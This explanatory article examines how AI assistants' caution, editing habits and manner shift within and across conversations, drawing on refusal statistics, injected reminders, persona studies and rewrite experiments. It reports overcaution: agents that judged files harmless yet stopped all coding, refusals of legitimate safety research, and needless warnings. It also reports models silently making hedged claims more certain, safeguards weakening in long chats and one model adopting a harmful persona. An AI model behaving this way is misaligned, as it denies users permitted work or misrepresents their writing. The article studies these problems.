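If a harmful answer counts as 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold for refusing is a 1% chance of harm. A model that correctly gave each of the poison requests a 7% chance of harm would still refuse them all.

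A warning inconveniences the reader less than a refusal, so it is worthwhile at even lower levels of risk. Suppose it causes a hundredth of the inconvenience and prevents a tenth as much harm. With the same figures as before, a warning is worth adding whenever the risk exceeds about 0.1%. Training doesn't include this calculation explicitly, but the people and reward models that score answers have to make a similar trade-off. As with verbal tics, the scores don't reflect how tiresome repeated warnings become.

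Newer models refuse far fewer harmless requests overall. Anthropic reported refusal rates well below 1% for the Claude 4 models of 2025 on its standard set of harmless requests. The rate can be much higher in particular fields. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* describes refusals to help with legitimate AI safety research as a known problem of earlier Claude models that partly persists. It cites a figure of 33% for Opus 4.7 from the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Safety researchers study deception and attacks, so their requests can look much like an attacker's.

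These figures come from different tests of different models, so they can't show a trend. But they do suggest why two users of the same model can disagree about how cautious it is. An editor of crime novels might often see refusals that an editor of cookbooks never sees. Refusal rates also leave out milder forms of caution, such as needless warnings in an answer that otherwise does what the user asked.

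### Reminders and switches that the user doesn't see

An application can also make a model more cautious partway through a conversation by adding an instruction, known as an injected reminder. In late summer 2025, users of Claude's chat app discovered one that appeared in long conversations. According to the copies they posted, Claude was to avoid flattery and emojis, assess the user's ideas critically, and watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. If it noticed such signs, it was to raise its concerns openly and could suggest professional help.

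Users saw Claude turn from friendly to cold partway through a project. Some complained that it had begun to question their mental health when they were only writing fiction or developing an idea. Anthropic's published system prompts for later models explain that Claude may forget its instructions over a long conversation, and that the company may therefore add reminders to the end of the user's message. Anthropic thus meant the reminder to keep Claude from drifting away from its instructions, but its effect looked like drift to users who didn't know about it.

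The second case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Whenever the assistant read a file, the software attached a reminder to consider whether the file was malware. In the version that users have reproduced, the reminder allowed Claude to analyse malware but required it to refuse to "improve or augment the code". The author presumably meant malicious code, but the instruction wasn't limited to it, so a model could take it to cover every file.

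A developer describes the result in *Regression*, a Hacker News thread from late April 2026. He was using Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service for running Claude on longer tasks, to write code for his employer. The agents checked each file for malware and concluded that it was harmless, but then took the reminder as a ban on writing any code and stopped. His company paid for each failed session.

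On 22 April, Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code 2.1.117 listed a fix for "incorrectly flagging file reads with a malware warning". The fix covered subagents (helpers that the main assistant starts for part of a task) running on a different model from the main one. The notes don't mention refusals or the wording of the reminder. The developer complained after this fix, but he was using a different product, which may not have received it.

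Bolt, a service for building apps with AI, reported similar symptoms. According to Bolt, Opus 4.7 sometimes commented on whether ordinary content was "malicious" or "benign", and then paused or failed to finish the task. Bolt described this as a formatting issue in the model's output and advised users to switch to an older model until it had a fix. The same reminder could have been responsible, but Bolt didn't give a cause in its notice.

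Users in the Hacker News thread suggested several remedies. One had told Claude that the code wasn't malware, after which it stopped checking those files. Another proposed that the software run the check and then delete it from the conversation, which would still cost money but would keep a long discussion of malware from influencing the rest of the session. Rewording the instruction so that it applied only to malicious code would be simpler.

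In the third case, the provider switched the model. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, apply safety guidelines more consistently.

Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many liked for its warmth, noticed that some answers seemed to come from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing the new system. He wrote that it chose a model separately for each message, so the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. A user who didn't know this could write one emotional sentence and find that the assistant's manner changed for a single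 reply. The fiction writer who asked Claude about alien biology had a similar experience.

Published system prompts are of limited help here. Anthropic publishes those for its chat apps, so readers can compare versions, as Willison (2026) did in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. But an injected reminder arrives later in the conversation, and a router operates outside the text. If an assistant abruptly turns cautious, the user can ask which model is answering and whether the latest message came with added instructions. The answer may be wrong, so it's worth checking against any model name the application displays.

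### Do blunt assistants become polite again?

Some users report a more gradual change, in which an assistant told to be blunt becomes polite again over a long conversation. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested this in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They used the models through a programming interface, which let them write the system prompt themselves.

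One system prompt described a sarcastic adviser who mocks the user but gives sound advice. Another described a cold, machine-like adviser who shows no empathy. In the default condition, the models had no such prompt. The researchers prepared 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They ran every script with every model in all three conditions, which produced 90,000 replies. Because the user's messages were the same in every condition, the researchers could compare a model's sarcastic or cold reply with its default reply to the same message.

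Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 7 on five scales. For the sarcastic persona, Reani and colleagues averaged the gaps between its scores and the default's for harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. For the cold persona, they averaged the gaps for empathic language and resemblance to a human. A smaller gap means the model has moved back towards its usual manner.

| Persona | Model | Gap early in the conversation | Gap late in the conversation | Share of the gap lost |
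|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% |
| Sarcastic | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% |
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% |
| Cold | GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% |
| Cold | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% |

The sarcastic and cold personas both worked well at first. DeepSeek and GPT then lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. All three models became somewhat warmer under the cold persona but kept most of their coldness. Both personas faded faster on serious subjects. Over 100 turns, the gap for the sarcastic persona shrank by 1.55 points in finance, medicine and mental health, compared with 0.67 in entertainment. The gap for the cold persona shrank by 0.62 and 0.29 points, respectively.

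The automatic ratings are a possible weakness. The researchers compared them with ratings from five people and found strong agreement on most scales, but only a moderate correlation of 0.54 on resemblance to a human, which makes up half of the cold persona's measure. Each reply also went to the rating model with three human-rated examples, which the software chose to match the persona, the subject and the stage of the conversation. If the examples from late in conversations had milder ratings, they could have made the late scores milder too. This can't explain the whole result, since Gemini's sarcasm hardly changed under the same procedure.

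The cause of the fading is less certain. Reani and colleagues see it as a sign of the provider's control over how a model relates to its users, and call the loss of coldness "affective default lock-in". But they used a sliding window for the long conversations, so the model received only the more recent text. If the persona prompt fell outside that window, the model would return to its default because it no longer had the instructions. Even if the prompt stayed, the early replies in character would drop out, and the model would have fewer examples of the style to continue.

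Both personas were harsher or colder than the default, so a return to the default and a general growth in politeness would look the same. Testing a persona warmer than the default would distinguish the two: if it cooled over time, the model would be returning to its default, while if it stayed warm or became warmer, that would support growing politeness. The scripted users also never responded to the assistant's tone, whereas a real user who wanted coldness could have complained when it began to fade.

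A case study of a single user hints that a model's caution can persist after the user objects to it. *Training Stratigraphy* (Claude and Luo, 2026) describes a relationship between Luo, an independent researcher, and Anthropic's Claude, which the paper lists as its first author. Over about eight months, they exchanged more than 47,000 messages, some of them romantic and sexual. Even when the context plainly invited direct sexual language, Claude tended to use metaphor instead. After Luo pointed out the habit, Claude could describe it but kept doing it.

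According to the paper, such trained habits return with each new context and usually weaken as a conversation grows longer, although sexual language could bring them back even in long conversations. In the persona study, by contrast, the default manner grew stronger over time. Luo's steady pressure in one direction may explain the difference. But the study has one user and no comparison group, and Claude and Luo say that their findings don't generalise. Part of their evidence is Claude's account of what it had intended to write, which nobody can check.

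They also attribute the habits to the weights on the grounds that Luo had replaced the system prompt. A programmer who uses the interface directly can do this. But some of the conversations took place in Anthropic's own app, where users can add instructions but can't remove the company's, so hidden text may have contributed to some of the softening.

### When caution fades, and when it is justified

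Models can also become less cautious over a conversation. Long coding sessions can make them hedge less. OpenAI described a more serious loss in August 2025, when it said that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that violated its safeguards. The parents of Adam Raine sued the company the day it published this. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

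A long conversation can therefore make a model either more cautious or less cautious, and a user can't predict which from its length alone.

A model that follows every style instruction also carries risks. Reani and colleagues also tried a persona prompt that called for unethical, psychologically harmful behaviour. They sent each model the same high-risk message about mental health 100 times. DeepSeek's service returned a block or an error every time, and GPT-4o-mini refused or dropped the persona every time. Gemini, which had been the best at staying sarcastic, played the harmful persona in all 100 trials. One message is a narrow test, but users who want an assistant to follow its instructions would be unlikely to want it to follow harmful ones like these.

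The number of people at risk is also large. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In the earlier formula, *H* is very large here, so a low threshold for stepping in is right.

Even a good safety system will mostly affect people who didn't need it. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of the users at risk and 99% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users are at risk, about 87% of the users it flags will be false alarms. Many of the complaints about unwanted caution could come from this group, and they would be accurate even though the system was working as designed.

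The response to a flag therefore matters a great deal. A novelist can easily ignore a brief question about whether she is all right. If the assistant refuses to continue, she loses her afternoon's work, and someone in real distress may lose the conversation when they most need it. The malware reminder was a poor measure because it added a check to every file, whatever the risk, and could stop the work even after the check found nothing wrong.

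## What do models change when they edit other people's writing?

The editor's third complaint was that the assistant splits her writers' long sentences in two. She had asked it to tidy the chapters, and a tidy chapter can have long sentences or short ones. A model has an editorial preference if it consistently changes text in the same direction when the request leaves the choice open. Correcting "recieve" isn't evidence of a preference, because any competent editor would do the same. But if a model told to "improve this" shortens the sentences of 70 authors out of 100 and lengthens those of only 10, its edits show a preference for shorter sentences.

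One edited chapter can't show that a model tends to shorten sentences, because the chapter's sentences may have been too long. Researchers need drafts by many people, ideally with a human revision of each draft for comparison.

### The same essays revised by students and by models

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The students had revised their drafts after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

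The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. In a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. Much of what they removed was first-person language, anecdotes and colloquial phrases. The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. On a measure that is zero when two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7.

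The essays became more formal and analytical, but also more emotional. Positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. Abdulhai and colleagues speculate that training on human approval favours whatever persuades most readers, which would explain both changes, but they didn't test this.

To compare content, the researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models moved the essays further and in much the same direction, into a region where none of the human essays lay. Embeddings also respond to wording, so some of this shift may be in style rather than content, but either way essays by different authors became more alike.

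Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. In one example, a student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, which contradicts the conclusion, and dropped the "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often a grammar check reverses an argument.

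They also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. 45 people worked without a model, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Among those who had it write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than in the group without a model. These heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone.

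The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but the participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong view on money may have been more willing to let the model write, so the model may not have caused all of the extra neutrality. The car essays moved away from neutrality, towards support for self-driving cars, so models evidently don't push every argument towards the middle.

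### How claims become more certain

The lost "perhaps" is part of a wider pattern. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 sentences about scientific findings and rewrite them in the style of The New York Times. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each result with its source and judged which expressed more certainty.

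Certainty is hard to judge, and the 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs often disagreed with one another. GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 for a typical single rater. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human rater, though individual verdicts remain uncertain.

Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and rewriting them as news changed 44% to 75%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain, in both science and medicine. GPT-5.4 nano showed no such tendency on scientific sentences but a strong one on medical sentences. Llama 3.3 weakened medical claims more often than it strengthened them.

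Journalists also drop hedges. When Belem and colleagues applied the same test to published news versions of the findings, they found changed certainty in 24% of them. This is only a rough benchmark, because the journalists may have had other information and aims. In some model families, larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of its news rewrites, compared with 75% for Haiku 4.5, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than the nano version.

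An assistant can add its own warnings to a text while removing the author's. A medical editor might notice an added note to consult a doctor but miss that "may reflect lung disease" has become "reflects lung disease".

### What happens when a model revises after criticism

Belem and colleagues asked models to paraphrase. Authors more often ask a model to respond to criticism, which Zamaraeva and colleagues tested in their work on "rather than". Models wrote papers from real abstracts, GPT-4o reviewed them, and each model then rewrote its own papers in response. None of the prompts contained a contrastive phrase. The table gives rates per 1,000 words for the papers based on abstracts from 2019.

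| Model | Papers | "Rather than", draft → revision | "X, not Y", draft → revision | Average words, draft → revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 1.62 → 1.98 | 0.22 → 0.57 | 8,453 → 8,992 |
| GPT-6-sol | 200 | 1.98 → 1.84 | 1.23 → 1.77 | 5,861 → 5,804 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | 0.89 → 1.08 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 3,708 → 4,705 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.10 → 0.31 | 8,246 → 10,346 |
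| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 | 0.75 → 0.91 | 0.07 → 0.32 | 7,514 → 9,021 |

GPT-6-sol used "rather than" less often in its revisions, but its combined rate for the two constructions still rose from 3.21 to 3.61. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the model seldom swapped one form for the other within a sentence, so most of the new contrasts must have arisen elsewhere in the text. The Claude models also made the papers they edited 20% to 27% longer, while GPT-6-sol hardly changed the length of its papers.

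GPT-5.6-sol's revised papers also contained more uses of "rather than" that annoyed readers. Of the 31 uses in its first drafts, one annotator found none annoying and the other found one. Of the 36 in the revised papers, the first annotator found 12 annoying and the second found 7. There was no such increase in GPT-6-sol's revisions.

Part of the reason may be what Zamaraeva and colleagues call disavowals, sentences in which writers clarify the status of their own claims, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a sample of uses from Claude papers, disavowals rose from 9 of 85 in first drafts to 17 of 75 in revisions. For GPT-6-sol, they rose from 3 of 50 to 13 of 50. If a reviewer complains that a paper claims too much, listing what it doesn't claim is an easy reply. This would also explain why these revisions made claims more modest, while Belem and colleagues' paraphrases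 tended to make them bolder. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because every revision followed a review. The models were also revising their own drafts, and might treat a human author's paper differently.

### Why repeated editing magnifies a small preference

Many texts go through a model more than once. An author might ask for a tidy-up, then a smoother version, then a final polish, and each edit starts from the previous result.

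Suppose that on each pass the model turns a plain sentence into its favoured form with probability 0.2, and turns a sentence already in that form back into a plain one with probability 0.05. If *x*ₙ is the share of sentences in the favoured form after *n* passes, then on average

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + 0.2(1 − *x*ₙ) − 0.05*x*ₙ = 0.2 + 0.75*x*ₙ

A text that starts with none of these sentences has 20% after one pass, then 35%, 46%, 55% and, after five passes, 61%. The general solution is

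*x*ₙ = 0.8 + (*x*₀ − 0.8) · 0.75ⁿ

so the share tends to 80%. At that point, the model converts a fifth of the remaining 20% of plain sentences on each pass and reverses a twentieth of the other 80%. Both come to 4% of the text and cancel out.

The final share depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If they were ten times smaller, at 0.02 and 0.005, the share would still approach 80%, though it would be under 10% after five passes. A preference too slight to notice in one edit can therefore dominate a text after enough edits by the model.

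The starting point also matters less with each pass. If one author never uses the favoured form and another uses it in every sentence, each pass shrinks the gap between them by a quarter, from 100 percentage points to 24 after five passes. Repeated editing would make their texts more alike even if the model had no information about either author.

The calculation assumes that the probabilities stay constant and that each pass depends only on the latest version. It also applies to a single text. Our editor brings a new chapter each Friday, and each starts from its author's own *x*₀. If she runs every chapter through the assistant once, this process gives the same 20% in spring and autumn. It could explain heavier edits in autumn only if she had started using more passes, or if edited text was getting back into her requests, for example through a stored note on style.

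A similar result exists for human learners. In iterated learning, each person learns a language or concept from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses what happens if these learners follow the rules of probability. Each learner starts with a prior *p*(*h*), the probability of each hypothesis *h* before seeing any examples. The learner then sees examples *d*, uses Bayes' rule to calculate *p*(*h* | *d*), draws one hypothesis at random from that distribution, and generates new examples from it.

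In the long run, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals its prior probability, whatever the first examples were. To see why, suppose that one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The examples *d* then appear with their overall probability *p*(*d*), and the next learner holds hypothesis *h*′ with probability

Σ *p*(*h*′ | *d*) · *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*′)

where the sum runs over all possible examples. The prior therefore reproduces itself. If the chain can also get from any hypothesis to any other without being locked into a fixed rotation, it approaches the prior from every starting point. Richer examples slow the process down but don't change where it ends.

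The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior, know how hypotheses give rise to examples, and see only the previous learner's output. It also assumes that each learner chooses a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If learners always pick the most probable hypothesis instead, the chain can exaggerate the prior.

Nobody has shown that a model editing a chapter meets the conditions for treating its default habits as its prior. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) deliberately avoid assuming that models have priors in the way people do, and instead measure how texts change as models pass them along.

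### Chains of rewrites in practice

Perez and colleagues tested six models on 20 texts written by people. They passed each text through 50 fresh copies of one model, with each copy working from the previous copy's output. They told the copies to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and tracked length, positivity, toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) and reading difficulty. The measure of difficulty depends partly on sentence length, so splitting long sentences would change the score.

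To find out where a chain was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the first:

final = *I* + *s* · initial

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the value *I*/(1 − *s*), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − |*s*|, which equals 1 if the starting text makes no difference. For five passes of the two-state chain above, this method would give an attractor at 80% with a strength of 0.76.

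Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. These attractors were strongest when the model continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one, so the model's own tendencies had more effect in freer tasks. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer.

The results of one pass were often a poor guide to the results of later ones. Reading difficulty could stay about the same after one rewrite but change dramatically over a whole chain of rewrites. In one task, Mistral's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first pass, but by the ninth, Llama's were much less toxic.

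When models paraphrase a text repeatedly, the wording sometimes alternates instead of settling on one version. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. Each version soon began to resemble the one two steps earlier. In one case, "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard" became "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection" and then changed back.

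This two-step cycle makes sense if the instruction demands a change, because versions A and B are each the most likely alternative to the other. When Wang and colleagues also supplied the previous version and required something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. On their measure, where 1 means every version is identical to the one two steps back, GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. In a separate test on paragraphs, repeated polishing scored 0.86, so the pattern isn't confined to paraphrasing.

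The cycles persisted when the researchers varied the prompt at random, rotated among four models or raised the temperature. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round only lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. An author who corrects a few words between passes may well see the old phrasing return in the next version. The experiment favoured repetition in one respect, because the researchers always continued from the most probable of ten candidates. Choosing one at random weakened the cycles with little loss of meaning.

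Repeated editing by a model can also reach a point where the text barely changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), Wu, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 edit 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each. The prompt asked the model to make the scientific writing clearer, more coherent and more concise while keeping every claim, method and number intact. At a temperature of zero, the first pass changed 5.9% of the text on average and the last changed only 0.03%. Every abstract reached a point where another pass changed nothing, after 2.6 passes on average.

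At the default temperature, the average change followed the curve

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923*t*) + 0.0070

Here Δₜ is the share of the text that changes, and *t* counts the passes from zero. The first term shrinks by about 60% with each pass, until only minor changes to less than 1% of the text remain. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once the changes stay below a small threshold. This would save time, but a model that stops making changes has only finished the edits it tends to make, and those could have removed the author's voice on the first pass.

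### Who decides that the edited version is better?

To check quality, Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the original, first edit and tenth edit of ten of the abstracts. It chose the tenth edit every time and scored those versions 5 out of 5 for clarity, conciseness and style, compared with 4.0, 3.9 and 3.5 for the originals. No human readers took part, so the result could reflect better abstracts or a stylistic bias that Gemini shares with GPT-5.5.

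The risk is greater when a model judges its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own texts from those of people and other models more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change this ability, the models' preference for their own texts rose with it. A model may also score its own text higher because the text is better, so tests for this bias need human ratings as a reference.

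Using a judge from another company removes only part of the problem. In Peng and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured needless "not X but Y" sentences even though it hadn't written them. Belem and colleagues used a GPT model to judge rewrites, some of which came from GPT models, so the judge may have favoured those. An older classifier from a different family ranked the three GPT versions in the same order, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for that ranking.

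When an assistant edits a chapter and then says the new version reads better, its opinion is weak evidence that the edit helped. The author's opinion is better evidence, preferably given before she knows which version is which.

### How to limit the effect

Narrow instructions help, particularly if they name what must stay the same. When Belem and colleagues asked models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and that of news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. Of the three requests, only the one about certainty removed most of the tendency towards bolder claims. Even then, about 40% of the sentences still changed in certainty, with increases and decreases roughly in balance, so an author would still have to check each hedge.

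Lowering a model's temperature, which makes its output less random, does not reliably reduce distortion. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes chains in which documents are translated into other languages and back, and Belem and colleagues cite it as evidence that a lower temperature reduces distortion. But in their own experiment, a temperature of zero increased the distortion of certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly towards bolder claims.

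Giving the model the original text at each pass stops its changes from building up. In the two-state chain, each edit of the original would put 20% of the sentences into the favoured form, compared with 61% after five edits in a row. The author can copy the changes she likes into her draft and submit that draft next time, so that only approved changes accumulate.

How much it helps to return to the original text before each paraphrase depends on the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Starting from the original each time would avoid about half of that. With the scientific findings, most of the distortion came on the first pass, which returning to the original can't undo.

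Samples of the author's prose should help in a different way, by making her habits more probable in the output. In the two-state chain, a sample that halved the chance of converting a plain sentence, from 0.2 to 0.1, would lower the final share of converted sentences from 80% to 67%. The experiments didn't test this. The closest evidence is that the models changed the students' essays less drastically when given the expert's comments, but comments on a draft aren't a sample of style. Any sample should also come from before the model began editing, or it will reinforce the model's own habits.

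An author can also ask for comments and make the changes herself. In the essay experiment, 28 of the 55 people with access to the model wrote most or all of the text themselves, using the model mainly for information or advice, if at all. Their essays resembled those of the people who worked without it, and they were just as likely to recognise their own voice in what they had written. They chose to work this way, so they may already have been more confident writers.

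## What shifts during a long session, and what does a new thread reset?

Suppose the editor works through a whole novel in one thread, a chapter at a time. By the twentieth chapter, the context holds nineteen edited chapters and all of her discussion with the assistant about them, while her original instructions are a few lines at the top. Because the context has changed, the twentieth edit comes from a different distribution than the first, even though the model's weights are the same.

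In most texts, the first page helps predict the second. Names recur, and a formal letter stays formal. A model trained to predict such texts learns to make words and patterns more likely once they have appeared. This lets it follow an example or keep a character's name consistent, but it also makes a verbal tic more likely to recur after its first use.

### Why one use of a phrase makes the next likelier

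In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a model that was very small by current standards up to 100 copies of a sentence and recorded the probability of each word in the next copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. Further copies raised it more, until it levelled off. Human writers almost never repeat a whole sentence straight away, so the model can't simply have been imitating its training texts. Xu and colleagues suggest that it had learned the shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words last time.

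Later experiments showed the same effect in other models. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations with two speech models. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

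A small calculation shows what this could do to a session. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of a model's answers in a new thread. After *n* answers, *k* of which contained the phrase, let the next answer contain it with probability

(1 + *k*)/(10 + *n*)

If the first answer contains the phrase, the probability for the second rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Averaged over many sessions, the rate stays at 10%, but their individual rates diverge. In the long run, about 13% of sessions use the phrase in more than a fifth of the answers, and 37% in fewer than one in twenty. A user in a session with a high rate would think the assistant had acquired a tic, when the rate was high because of chance in a few early answers.

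In this formula, the rare large rises and the frequent small falls cancel out on average, but real models may not follow it. If each use raised the probability by more than the formula predicts, and the falls stayed the same, the average rate would rise. Xu and colleagues also found that sentences the model was already likely to produce usually gained the most from repetition. If this holds for phrases in chat, a default habit would grow more easily than an unusual expression.

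These experiments used exact repetition, often many times in a row, which rarely happens in an editing session. Xu and colleagues found endless loops mainly when the model always chose the most probable word. Chat assistants usually choose words with some randomness, which weakens the effect.

### What happens without the earlier answers

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a model's earlier answers changes its later ones, using real conversations and four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They first looked for cases where something from an earlier answer had wrongly carried over into a later one. In one case, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for a different method, and the new code still contained a setting for the old one. An automatic check found such carry-over in 104 of 729 answers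 by GPT-5.2, or about 14%.

For the three most common kinds of carry-over, 96 cases in all, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and the carry-over disappeared in every case. This rules out the length of the conversation as the sole cause. The result is weaker than it sounds, though, because unrelated text contains little that could carry over, and some of the errors might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history. The kind that included habits of style accounted for only six cases, which the researchers didn't retest.

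Their evidence on length is more relevant to style. When they replaced each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary and kept the user's messages, the typical answer was about 25% shorter. With the full history, the models tended to revisit their earlier answers instead of addressing the new request.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how a model's earlier answers affect its success at a task. In each conversation, the user revealed a problem in mathematics, coding or another field one piece at a time. The researchers then kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by only 0.027. In a smaller sample, the same change raised the score by 0.069, and repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original answers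 raised it by 0.068, so the harm came from the content of the answers rather than their length.

The researchers also examined 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing one answer at a time and regenerating the rest. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. Some of the improvements could be chance, because the researchers had selected conversations with poor scores and tried several replacements in each. Still, a single early answer can evidently make the rest of a session worse. If the application allows it, an editor who notices a bad edit could change the request that produced it, so that the edit doesn't stay in the context as an example.

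### The user's manner and the fading of instructions

The model can copy from the user's messages as well as its own, since both are part of the context. If an editor keeps calling sentences "baggy", the assistant might start using the word in its comments.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence from an older experiment. The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with one playing the user. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be very joyful. The researchers then returned to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question, and used a program to check how well the reply followed the instruction.

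In one experiment, researchers ran 200 conversations between Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and a second chatbot that played the user. Llama 2 gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the simulated user's, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the other chatbot's messages. The experiment tested things such as languages, characters and answer formats, so it doesn't show how readily a model adopts an ordinary user's favourite words.

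The researchers looked for an explanation in attention, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier word fragment contributes to the next one. The weights *α*ᵢ that one attention unit gives to all earlier fragments add up to one. The system prompt's share is therefore

*π* = Σ *α*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the fragments of the system prompt. If every fragment had the same weight, a prompt of 200 fragments would receive 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 fragments and 2% in a context of 10,000.

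In the paper's example, from a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention going to the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote an answer, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Simple dilution can't explain these drops. The paper also acknowledges that attention and obedience declining together doesn't prove that one causes the other. It presents a method for increasing attention to the system prompt while the model is running, but using it requires access to the model's internals.

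Current models can handle far longer contexts. They also differ in how well they keep to instructions, as Reani and colleagues found when they tested sarcastic and cold personas.

### The assistant axis

A model's manner also depends on the subject of the conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this by measuring activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. They had three open models answer the same 240 questions in their default manner and in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. They call the direction of the difference between the two sets' average activations the assistant axis. Activations further along it are more like those of the default assistant and less like those of a model playing another character.

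The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the default during coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems and philosophical discussions about AI.

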